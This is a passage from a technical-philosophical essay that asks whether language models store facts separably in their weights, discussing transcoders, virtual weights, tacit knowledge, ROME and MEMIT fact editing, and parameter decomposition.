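$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

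This matrix turns $a$ into zero and leaves $b$ unchanged. If the layer computes $h = Wx$, replacing the weights $W$ with $PW$ makes this effect permanent for every input. The network then loses its disposition to produce the first feature in this layer but keeps its disposition to produce the second. The two dispositions are separable even though the features' directions overlap and the dispositions may share every weight in $W$.

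That construction needs a linear readout free of interference, so it fails in the earlier example, where a single weight of 2 doubles two features that share one unit along opposite directions. When only one feature is active, researchers can set it to zero without affecting inputs on which the other is active. But no change to the weight removes only one disposition, because deleting the first requires a weight of 0 and keeping the second requires a weight of 2. If a later layer has one ReLU unit for positive signals and another for negative ones, researchers could remove one feature there and keep the other, so whether the weights are separable can also depend on which weights one looks at.

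Both examples have features that a sparse autoencoder could find and researchers could switch off. Finding features and switching them off is therefore not enough to show whether the dispositions behind them can be separated. That requires connecting the features to the weights, which researchers have tried to do in two ways.

### Replacing a layer with sparse parts

One way is the transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives. A transcoder receives the input $x$ of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output $y$:

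$$z = \text{ReLU}(Ux + b), \qquad \hat y = Dz + c.$$

The loss is the same as for an autoencoder, except that it compares $\hat y$ with $y$. The transcoder is a feed-forward layer, much wider than the original and with few units active at once. Each latent has a row $u$ of $U$, which determines when it is active, and a column $d$ of $D$, which it adds to the output.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed transcoders because they couldn't use autoencoders to determine what a feed-forward layer does in general. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames before the layer helps to activate some feature after it. This result doesn't establish whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active when the later one isn't. The first feature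 acts on the second through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection can vary from sentence to sentence.

With transcoders, part of the connection is fixed. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. An active latent $i$ adds $z_i d_i$ to this total, and a latent $j$ in a later transcoder reads the total with its own row $u_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$, before the later ReLU, is therefore

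$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot u_j).$$

The value $z_i$ depends on the sentence, but $d_i \cdot u_j$ is the same for all sentences and can be computed without running any text through the model. Dunefsky and colleagues applied the same idea to the model's input by multiplying the vector of every token in the vocabulary by a latent's row. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From these they could tell, without looking at any sentences, that the latent responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

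"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" reports results for transcoders trained on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 autoencoder latents had an interpretable pattern. Transcoders also did at least as well as autoencoders at keeping codes sparse and the model's predictions accurate. That result is better evidence about computation than reconstruction of the same activations would be, because it counts a transcoder's error in imitating a computation.

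It is still not evidence that the original weights have parts. Return to the single weight of 2 that doubles two features sharing one unit. A transcoder with two latents can replace it:

$$2h = 2\,\text{ReLU}(h) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(-h).$$

The two sides are equal for every $h$, including values that never occur in the data. Deleting the first latent removes the doubling of the first feature without affecting the second, which no change to the original weight could do. In this example, the transcoder is exact and has a separate part for each feature, even though the weight it replaces does not.

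In a real model, the transcoder never matches the layer perfectly, and it might also work differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by different steps. The risk may be greater for cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and can write to many later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) studies a small logical network whose workings are known, and finds that these transcoders can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step computations that gives the same results. For example, if a network gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, a transcoder that goes straight from Dallas to Austin would predict the network's answers but leave out its use of the fact that Dallas is in Texas.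 A mistake of this kind would undermine an answer to the question about Clouseau.

Shi and colleagues accordingly put transcoders in a family of "functional replacement" methods, separate from those that split the trained weights.

### Connections between features

The other way keeps the original weights and describes them by how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. Researchers call these strengths, $b_j \cdot (Wa_i)$, virtual weights. If a network stores "the hotel is closed" as a connection between two features, one would look for it among the virtual weights.

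But many of these connections have no function. Suppose the sending layer has two units and represents three features: the hotel along $(1, 0)$, the bakery along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the school along $(0.6, -0.8)$. The receiving unit stands for "closed", and the network has learned only that the hotel is closed. With weights of $(1, 0)$ into that unit, the three connections have strengths of 1, 0.6 and 0.6. Other weights wouldn't help much, because whenever the hotel's strength is 1, the strengths for the bakery and the school add up to 1.2.

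The network may never act on its weaker connections for the bakery and the school, although someone who read connections as beliefs would conclude that it also believes, a little less firmly, that both are closed. If the receiving unit has a bias of −0.7 and a ReLU, the hotel produces an activation of 0.3, while the bakery and the school each produce none on their own. The unwanted connections matter only on unusual inputs. When the bakery and the school come up together, their inputs total 1.2 and the activation is 0.5, which is higher than for the hotel. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make a network go wrong.

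They offer two ways to identify which connections are interference. The first compares the actual strengths with the ideal ones, which a network would have if each could be set separately. In the example the ideal strengths are 1, 0 and 0, so the interference is 0, 0.6 and 0.6. The second deletes one connection at a time and checks whether the network's predictions get worse. Both take too much computation to apply to every connection in a large model. Olah and colleagues expect that they may eventually need billions of features, and the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features.

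A connection's size does not reliably show whether the connection is real. In the one-layer language model of Turner and colleagues, a feature for Chinese text has its largest connections to pieces of Chinese characters, as expected. But a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words has its largest connections to pieces of Arabic script. Ranking the connections by their effect on the output moves the Arabic ones down, but some harmful connections remain among the useful ones.

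Turner and colleagues estimated that about 2.4 percent of the connections account for 90 percent of the total benefit, with each connection's benefit measured separately. That is still about 8 million connections, in a model with 2.9 million parameters. Keeping 99 percent of the benefit takes 13.6 percent of the connections, or about 45 million. The researchers suspect that better features would reduce the number of connections needed.

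They note in passing that deleting a single virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the model's own parameters, which matters more for the dispute about holism than these numbers do. In the example, deleting only the hotel's connection would mean strengths of 0, 0.6 and 0.6, and no choice of the two weights gives those strengths. So a list of virtual weights can describe exactly what a network does, item by item, without dividing the network's own weights in the same way.

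Setting both weights to zero still removes the information that the hotel is closed. Afterwards, neither the bakery nor the school activates the unit, just as neither did by itself before. The three items share connections, but one can be removed without affecting the others' behaviour on ordinary inputs because the bias discards small interference. How separable the items in a network are may therefore depend on how much a change is allowed to disturb the others, and on which inputs one counts.

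### Davies and Budding on tacit knowledge

Martin Davies asked in 1990 what it would take for a network to know a rule or a fact without having it written down anywhere. He called this tacit knowledge and placed it between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A system has explicit knowledge if it looks up a stored statement. It merely conforms to a rule if its answers fit the rule, however it arrives at them. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. Its answers may fit both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, so the fit alone doesn't show which rule guides the network.

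Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

- People must be able to describe the system's inputs and outputs in terms of what they mean.
- Inputs and outputs that exemplify the same fact must have a common cause inside the system, a mechanism that takes part in all of them. He called this causal systematicity.
- The inputs that go through this mechanism must share some property that leads them to it. He called this syntactic structure, although it has nothing to do with grammar.

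Suppose a network completes sentences about where the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are. If it uses one mechanism to complete every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, it meets the condition of a common cause. If it has memorised each sentence separately, it doesn't, even if its answers are the same. An experiment can distinguish the two cases, because interfering with a common mechanism changes the answers to all the sentences about the tower, while interfering with one memorised sentence changes only that answer.

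Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the condition about shared properties. He relied on Smolensky's observation that a network's pattern for a word changes with context. For example, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that the same mechanism processes them all.

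Budding replies that this condition is too strong. Her weaker version requires only that inputs with related meanings be close together, because the network will then tend to process them in the same way. Language models begin by turning words into vectors, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Closeness alone doesn't guarantee similar processing, since a nonlinear network can treat two nearby vectors quite differently. Her evidence for similar processing comes from experiments in which researchers edited a fact in a model's weights and the change carried over to most paraphrases.

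Features may offer a better reply that keeps Davies's original condition. Two different vectors can have a component exactly in common. If "drinking coffee" produces $(1,1,0)$ and "a cup of coffee" produces $(1,0,1)$, both contain the direction $(1,0,0)$, and a later unit that reads this direction responds equally to both. Smolensky's shifting patterns rule this out only if the coffee component changes with the context. Latents such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge suggest that some components are fairly stable across contexts.

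Even if language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, that would not establish separable storage. Suppose, in the Eiffel Tower example, that every sentence about the tower activates one feature, and that one matrix, shared by thousands of landmarks, turns that feature into "Paris". All the sentences have a common cause, but we still don't know whether anyone could remove the tower's location from the matrix without disturbing other landmarks. Budding also requires that the mechanism for one fact play no part in answers about other facts, which is much closer to separability. She is most cautious about this requirement. The edits sometimes affected unrelated facts, and she gives superposition as a possible reason why the mechanisms in a network might not be cleanly divided.

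Separable storage also does not establish tacit knowledge, because Davies's condition requires many answers to depend on one thing, and separability requires only that different things depend on different parts. The network that memorised each sentence could have a separately deletable part for every one of them and still have no common mechanism for the fact that the tower is in Paris. Budding's argument is therefore best taken as support for the weaker claim that some facts in a language model work as units when the model uses them, which is already more than Ramsey and colleagues expected of a network like theirs.

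### Three kinds of holism again

Evidence from activations slightly supports, rather than weakens, the claim that items have no separate location in the weights. The more features researchers find in the layers on both sides of a matrix, the more connections between features have to share its weights.

The claim that networks storing the same item share no useful property now looks weaker. Ramsey and colleagues said that connectionist theory had no terms for such a property, but features provide some. Two networks can differ in every weight and still both have a feature that responds to Arabic script and raises the probability of more Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues matched latents across two separately trained networks, which is some evidence that this happens. But those networks were small and had the same design, and networks that share a feature for a topic don't necessarily share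 a belief about it.

The claim that items have no separate causal role has two parts. The first is that nobody could find one item at work while others are idle, and the second is that nobody could remove one item alone. Features that researchers can identify and switch off are good evidence against the first part, at least for items as broad as topics. They leave the second part open, because two features can never interfere with each other in use and still both depend on the same indivisible weight.

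## Tests carried out on the weights themselves

Features in the activations leave open whether anyone could remove a single item from the weights. More direct evidence against weight-level holism would be a division of the weights into components with three properties:

- Removing or changing one component changes one item and leaves the others as they were.
- The network needs each component on some inputs and can do without it on others.
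- Together, the components account for the whole weight matrix.

Henry can forget where his keys are only if the first property holds, and the question about Clouseau requires the second. The third rules out a network with a few separable items and a large indivisible remainder. Having the third property proves little by itself, because Garcia and colleagues showed that any feed-forward layer, even one with random weights, can be written as a sum of traces using any sufficiently varied set of examples.

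### Changing one stored fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, published by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022, introduced ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a model. They first looked for where a model stores a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They scrambled the vectors for the tower's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations at one place at a time. Restoring the activations of feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the name, did the most to bring the answer back.

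ROME treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one such layer as an associative memory. The key $k$ is the activation vector that the tower's name produces there. ROME searches for a value $v$ that would make the model answer "Rome", and then adds an outer product to the weights:

$$W' = W + (v - Wk)\,u^T, \qquad u \cdot k = 1.$$

The key now produces exactly $v$. Many vectors $u$ satisfy the condition, and ROME uses the one with the smallest average squared dot product with the keys that ordinary text produces.

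The formula works perfectly on a small memory. The matrix with rows $(2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0, 2)$ stores $(1, 1)$ under the key $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ under the overlapping key $\tfrac12(1,1,1,-1)$. To change the first value to $(-1,-1)$, take $u = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1)$, which is orthogonal to the second key. The result is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 2/3 & 2/3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix} u^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & -2 \\ -2/3 & -2/3 & -2/3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

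Every weight has changed, but the second key still produces $(1,-1)$. A language model has far more keys than dimensions, so $u$ can't be orthogonal to all the other keys, and each edit slightly changes other answers.

Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the place where tracing seemed to locate a fact was almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit, and edits often worked in other layers. This can happen because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. Suppose several layers together add 3 units in favour of "Paris". An edit that makes another layer add 5 units in favour of "Rome" will change the answer, even though everything that favoured "Paris" is still in the weights.

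### Thousands of edits in a row

Recent work has mostly examined the effects of editing the same model repeatedly. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) tested the editing method ROME on GPT-2 XL, measuring how many edits the model retained and how well it preserved unrelated answers. Both scores fell to zero within 25 edits, and ROME collapsed in the same way on the larger GPT-J. MEMIT, a successor that spreads each change over several layers, kept both scores at 1.0 on GPT-J for as long as the test recorded them.

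According to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), MEMIT can insert thousands of facts in one pass, but repeated use makes the model's unrelated behaviour drift and eventually causes catastrophic forgetting. A later method, AlphaEdit, restricts $u$ to directions orthogonal to the keys of the facts that should stay the same. If such directions exist, this protects those facts completely. But *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that researchers estimate the directions from a limited sample of keys, so some leakage remains and builds up.

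In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), most of the existing methods compared were struggling after 6,000 single edits to models such as Llama 3 8B. In one example from *HiEdit* (2026), a model's answer about Carrick Roads, an estuary in Cornwall, broke down into repetitions of "Carr" after 8,000 edits with AlphaEdit. HiEdit's own method, which chooses different layers for different facts, still produced sensible answers after 20,000 edits in the paper's examples.

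Edits that are nearly perfect one at a time can do serious damage in bulk because their small errors accumulate. If each edit changes an unrelated answer by 1 percent of its size, in a random direction, the changes add up to about 5 percent after 25 edits and 77 percent after 6,000. ROME collapses within 25 edits, which is much too fast for this accumulation to explain, so some of its edits must do more damage or the damage must have another cause.

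### Overriding a fact and removing it

ROME's formula uses the old fact only through $Wk$, the layer's output for that key before the edit. The formula works just as well if $W$ is random, or if the layer never contributed to the old answer. A successful edit therefore shows that someone can add a trace that changes one answer, but not that training had stored the old fact in a separate trace.

Reversing an edit is no better as evidence. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) proposes a way to undo selected edits and tests it on models that have undergone a series of edits. Even if the method works perfectly, it only separates the edits from one another and from the original weights. Researchers already know that the edits are separate additions because they made them, but they don't know whether the original facts are stored separately.

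A more informative experiment would remove a fact without replacing it. The network should then answer like one that had never learned the fact, even on questions that require reasoning from it, and nothing else should change.

Side effects are weak evidence for holism too. ROME and MEMIT edited the same model in the same test, so the way it stored facts can't explain why only one method ruined it. A clumsy edit would damage neighbouring facts even if each fact were stored in a separate part of the model.

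### Four requirements for a split

Parameter decomposition doesn't start from a chosen fact. It tries to split all the weights at once into components that meet four requirements:

1. The components sum to the trained weights.
2. On any one input, the network needs as few of them as possible.
3. Removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

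Current methods break each weight matrix into single outer products, the same form as the simplest memory trace. Researchers call these pieces subcomponents because a complete mechanism may consist of several in different matrices. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so these methods can in principle find separate mechanisms for features in superposition.

The memory with eight weights meets all four requirements if its inputs are the two keys $k_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$ and $k_2 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$. For example, when the input is $k_1$, one can keep all, half or none of the second trace.

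The phrase "in any combination" excludes splits that pass only when all the supposedly unneeded components are removed together. Suppose someone adds two more components to this memory, $Q = (1,0)^T k_1^T$ and $-Q$. They cancel, so the sum is still correct, and removing both doesn't change the output for the input $k_1$. But removing only $-Q$ changes that output from $(1,1)$ to $(2,1)$, so the split fails.

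The same requirement also rules out a larger-scale form of cheating. Someone could invent a separate component for every text in the training data, make it reproduce the network's output on that text, and declare all the other components unneeded there. The outputs would match perfectly, but the components would have nothing to do with how the network works. The outputs stop matching when some of the "unneeded" components are left on.

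Nobody can try every combination, so a second network learns to predict how much the first one needs each subcomponent on a given input. Its prediction $g$ runs from 0 for unneeded to 1 for fully needed. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

$$g + (1 - g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A fully needed subcomponent stays as it is, while an unneeded one can take any strength up to its full size. Training keeps the output close to the original and pushes the values of $g$ down.

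Bushnaq and colleagues tested this method in 2025 on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. It recovered the mechanisms in every model, including one whose mechanisms spanned several layers. An earlier method needed as much memory for each component as for the whole network, and researchers had to tell it roughly how many components to expect on each input. The toy models did not test how to work out which subcomponents belong together, because knowing the mechanisms made this easy to see.

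### A language model in ten thousand pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to decompose a full language model, a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, but left out the embedding table, so the test does not cover anything the model stores there.

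The method had 38,912 subcomponents available and used about 10,000. On an average token, the model needed 205 of them, or 2.1 percent of those in use. Many respond to something recognisable. One in the second layer's attention responds to the word "it", and another to words such as "and", "or" and "but".

The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents switched on. A lower loss is better, and the last column gives the share of the original training that the model needed to reach the same loss.

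| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with $g$ above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents account for the weights almost completely. A leftover term makes the sum exact by definition, and leaving it out raises the loss by only 0.01. The claim that 205 subcomponents are enough for a token is less accurate. Using only those raises the loss by 0.23, which returns it to its level early in the model's training.

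Dictionaries of activations tend to split a feature into more latents as they grow, but the number of subcomponents this decomposition used stayed about the same when the researchers made between half and four times as many available. They also checked for splitting by matching directions between runs of different sizes. For transcoders, 57 percent of the latents in a small dictionary had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7 percent of the subcomponents. This comparison is hard to interpret because the subcomponents from different runs weren't very similar.

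### Searching for the worst combination

The 2025 method removed unneeded subcomponents only at random. The main change is to add an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the combination of removals that most changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues then used the KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions had moved from the original. The divergence is zero for identical predictions and at most 10.8 for a model that gives all 50,277 tokens the same probability.

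| Steps of search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 160 steps, the predictions are further from the original than blind guessing would be. So removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents ruins the model's predictions, and the decomposition doesn't strictly meet the third requirement.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that strict success might be undesirable. If a network has many mechanisms in superposition, each idle one adds a little noise, and the noise normally cancels. An adversary can choose to remove only the mechanisms whose noise is negative. With 10,000 idle mechanisms that each add 0.001 or −0.001, the total noise is usually about 0.1, but the adversary can raise it to 5. It would be odd to conclude from this that the network was using all 10,000.

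This is a reasonable defence of some failures, but the adversary's success after 160 steps is hard to attribute to noise alone. In these measurements, the adversary had to use the same removals for all 65,536 tokens in a batch, a restriction meant to stop it from exploiting the noise on particular inputs. The researchers also expect a better decomposition to be considerably more robust.

The adversary also affects which subcomponents seem responsible for an answer. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With all but six subcomponents switched off, the probability rises to 0.895. These six form two pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other detecting the verb "lost". But if the adversary can switch on some of the other subcomponents, the probability falls below 0.0005. A set of 150 subcomponents is more robust, though the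 adversary can still lower the probability to 0.443.

An explanation of how the model reached "her" that cites only the six subcomponents might therefore be far too simple. They can produce the word, but they don't suppress the parts of the network that favour other words. Similarly, an explanation of Clouseau's conclusion would be incomplete if it cited a belief that was enough for that conclusion but left out everything that kept him from reaching a different one.

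### Editing one component by hand

If the subcomponents are real parts of the model, changing one should have a predictable effect. In the online version of the paper, the researchers describe an edit to a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that favours the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Simply changing what follows a colon wouldn't have worked, because colons have many other uses.

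The researchers also trained small add-on matrices, called LoRAs, to make the same change. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed text in general more. LoRAs trained on 947 examples did better on both measures. The researchers say they picked a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

The edit is better evidence about storage than a ROME edit, because the decomposition had identified the part before anyone decided to change it. However, the new output is a strong signal that could override the other subcomponents for emoticons. The researchers list five of these in the same matrix. The edit shows that this part is active at the right times, but not that it contains the model's knowledge of emoticons.

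### The inputs decide where to cut

Even a perfect decomposition might not be the only one. Take the eight weights again:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the inputs are $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$ and $\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$, the best split is into the two original traces, each of which covers all eight weights. The network then needs one trace per input. If the inputs are instead $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, it needs both traces every time, and a better split is

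$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose parts have no nonzero weight in common. The same matrix is therefore two completely overlapping memories or two separate circuits, and only the inputs decide which. If all four inputs are equally common, the two splits tie, with an average of 1.5 components per input.

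We can't tell whether a network's weights have separate parts without specifying which inputs the network receives. Parameter decomposition uses inputs when it runs text through the network to judge which parts the network needs. The holist's sharp contrast between evidence from activations and evidence about weights is hard to maintain, because a test of the weights needs both.

Different runs of the 2026 method give only partly similar results. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starts and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write and 0.52 for those they read, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole subcomponents it was 0.28, which overstates the disagreement because the cosine between two outer products is the product of the cosines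 of their parts. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81 for one kind and 0.61 for another.

The researchers doubt that there has to be one correct decomposition. Networks may be easy to train because they have so many equally good solutions, and there could also be many equally good decompositions. This would be a serious problem for the question about Clouseau, though not for someone who only wants to remove an item, since they need just one good decomposition. If only the hotel belief is active in one decomposition and both beliefs are active in an equally good one, there is no fact about which he used.

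### Tying components to features

One way to reduce this freedom is to require each component to match something in the activations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) introduced a method that fits a sparse dictionary and a set of weight components together, pairing each component with one latent. A component is active exactly when its latent is active. The active components together must reproduce the output of the weight matrix, and the latents must reproduce the activations.

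Cao and colleagues tried this on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, which has about a hundred times as many parameters as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. They gave a language model four examples that activate a component and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For Qwen, it chose correctly 57 percent of the time with the new method and 22 percent with the adversarial method, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The adversarial method did somewhat better on GPT-2 small, at 37 percent. It was designed to decompose a whole network, so this comparison may understate how well it works, but the comparison is still a reason to doubt that the 2026 results will carry over easily to larger models.

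Cao and colleagues also removed components from the weights and measured how much the intended feature changed relative to other features. For Qwen, the ratio was 6.7 times as high as when they removed random components. With the adversarial method, it was no higher than chance.

This is good evidence that the components are related to the weights, but the method drops two of the four requirements. The components don't have to sum to the matrix, and unneeded ones don't have to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested both conditions and left them out because the effects were mixed or harmful.

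The omission matters for holism because a method that doesn't check whether its components sum to the original weight could find separate parts where there are none. The single weight of 2 that doubles two features along opposite directions has no separate part for each feature. Such a method could still find two components there, one active for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, with weights that sum to 4.

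Something similar may occur in real models. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some of their subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated functions, one when the input pointed along the direction they read and the other when it pointed the opposite way. They regard this as a flaw in the decomposition and added a penalty to discourage it. But in some cases the weights may have no separate part for each function.

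### Mechanisms that don't simply add up

Another objection is that a network's mechanisms may not combine by addition. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of matrices, but the weights act through nonlinear units, so the effect of one component can depend on another. In the earlier ReLU example, removing the changes that subtract 3 has an effect only if the changes that add 2 are still there.

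Parameter decomposition can handle this case, but with an odd result. It counts the component that subtracts 3 as needed, because removing it alone changes the output. But that component is needed only to block the one that adds 2, which is unneeded by the same standard. Interactions of this kind may help explain why "her" takes 150 subcomponents when six can produce it.

Bushnaq and colleagues partly avoid assuming that effects add. Their method puts the reduced weights back into the original network, with all its nonlinear units, and checks the final output. They assume simple effects later, when they draw graphs of how subcomponents influence one another, because these graphs summarise each influence on a particular input as a single number. They say that such a graph doesn't fully explain the computation and that nobody could calculate the model's output from it.

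The researchers also found what they call preliminary evidence that subcomponents in the feed-forward layers interact more simply than they might have. They guess that a network can't have many strong interactions if most of its subcomponents can be removed in any combination. They also say they have no general measure of how simple a component is, so a split with few, simple-looking components might still leave a complicated computation.

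### Whether these components are the hidden code

Ramsey and colleagues conceded in 1990 that a hidden code in the weights, with a discrete part for each belief, would seriously undermine their case. Parameter decomposition has shown that the weights of a real language model divide, at least approximately, into parts that people can describe, and that the model uses different parts on different inputs. This is some of the structure they thought such networks lacked. Its presence makes it harder to argue that shared weights by themselves rule out separate causal roles.

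However, the parts found so far do much more general jobs than storing a belief. Apart from the examples about pronouns and emoticons, the main case studies concern closing brackets and attending to the previous word. One subcomponent is in use on 99.8 percent of tokens. When Cao and colleagues decomposed all of GPT-2 small, they found a component for tokens that follow a name, but none specifically for tokens that follow "John". Another component responds to all three of NBC, ABC and Fox. The *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, the company behind the 2026 decomposition, uses "Paris is the capital of France" as an example of knowledge that should be removable when a text doesn't call for it, but the case studies don't include a component for a fact like that.

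A rough count suggests that this model has too few subcomponents for most facts to have their own. At 2 bits per weight, the 28 million weights that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed could hold 2.8 million facts of 20 bits. Even at a hundredth of that rate, they would hold 28,000 facts, but there are only 10,000 subcomponents. Many facts would then have to share subcomponents or depend on combinations of them.

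Such combinations could still be a discrete code, just as sentences are combinations of the same few letters. Erasing a sentence in a word processor leaves other sentences intact because each has its own copies of the letters, but all the facts that depend on a subcomponent share that one part. Deleting the subcomponent that carries the information that a princess is female would probably affect more than princesses, since it also responds to women's names. Erasing one fact would require changing how several subcomponents work together without disturbing the other facts that use them.
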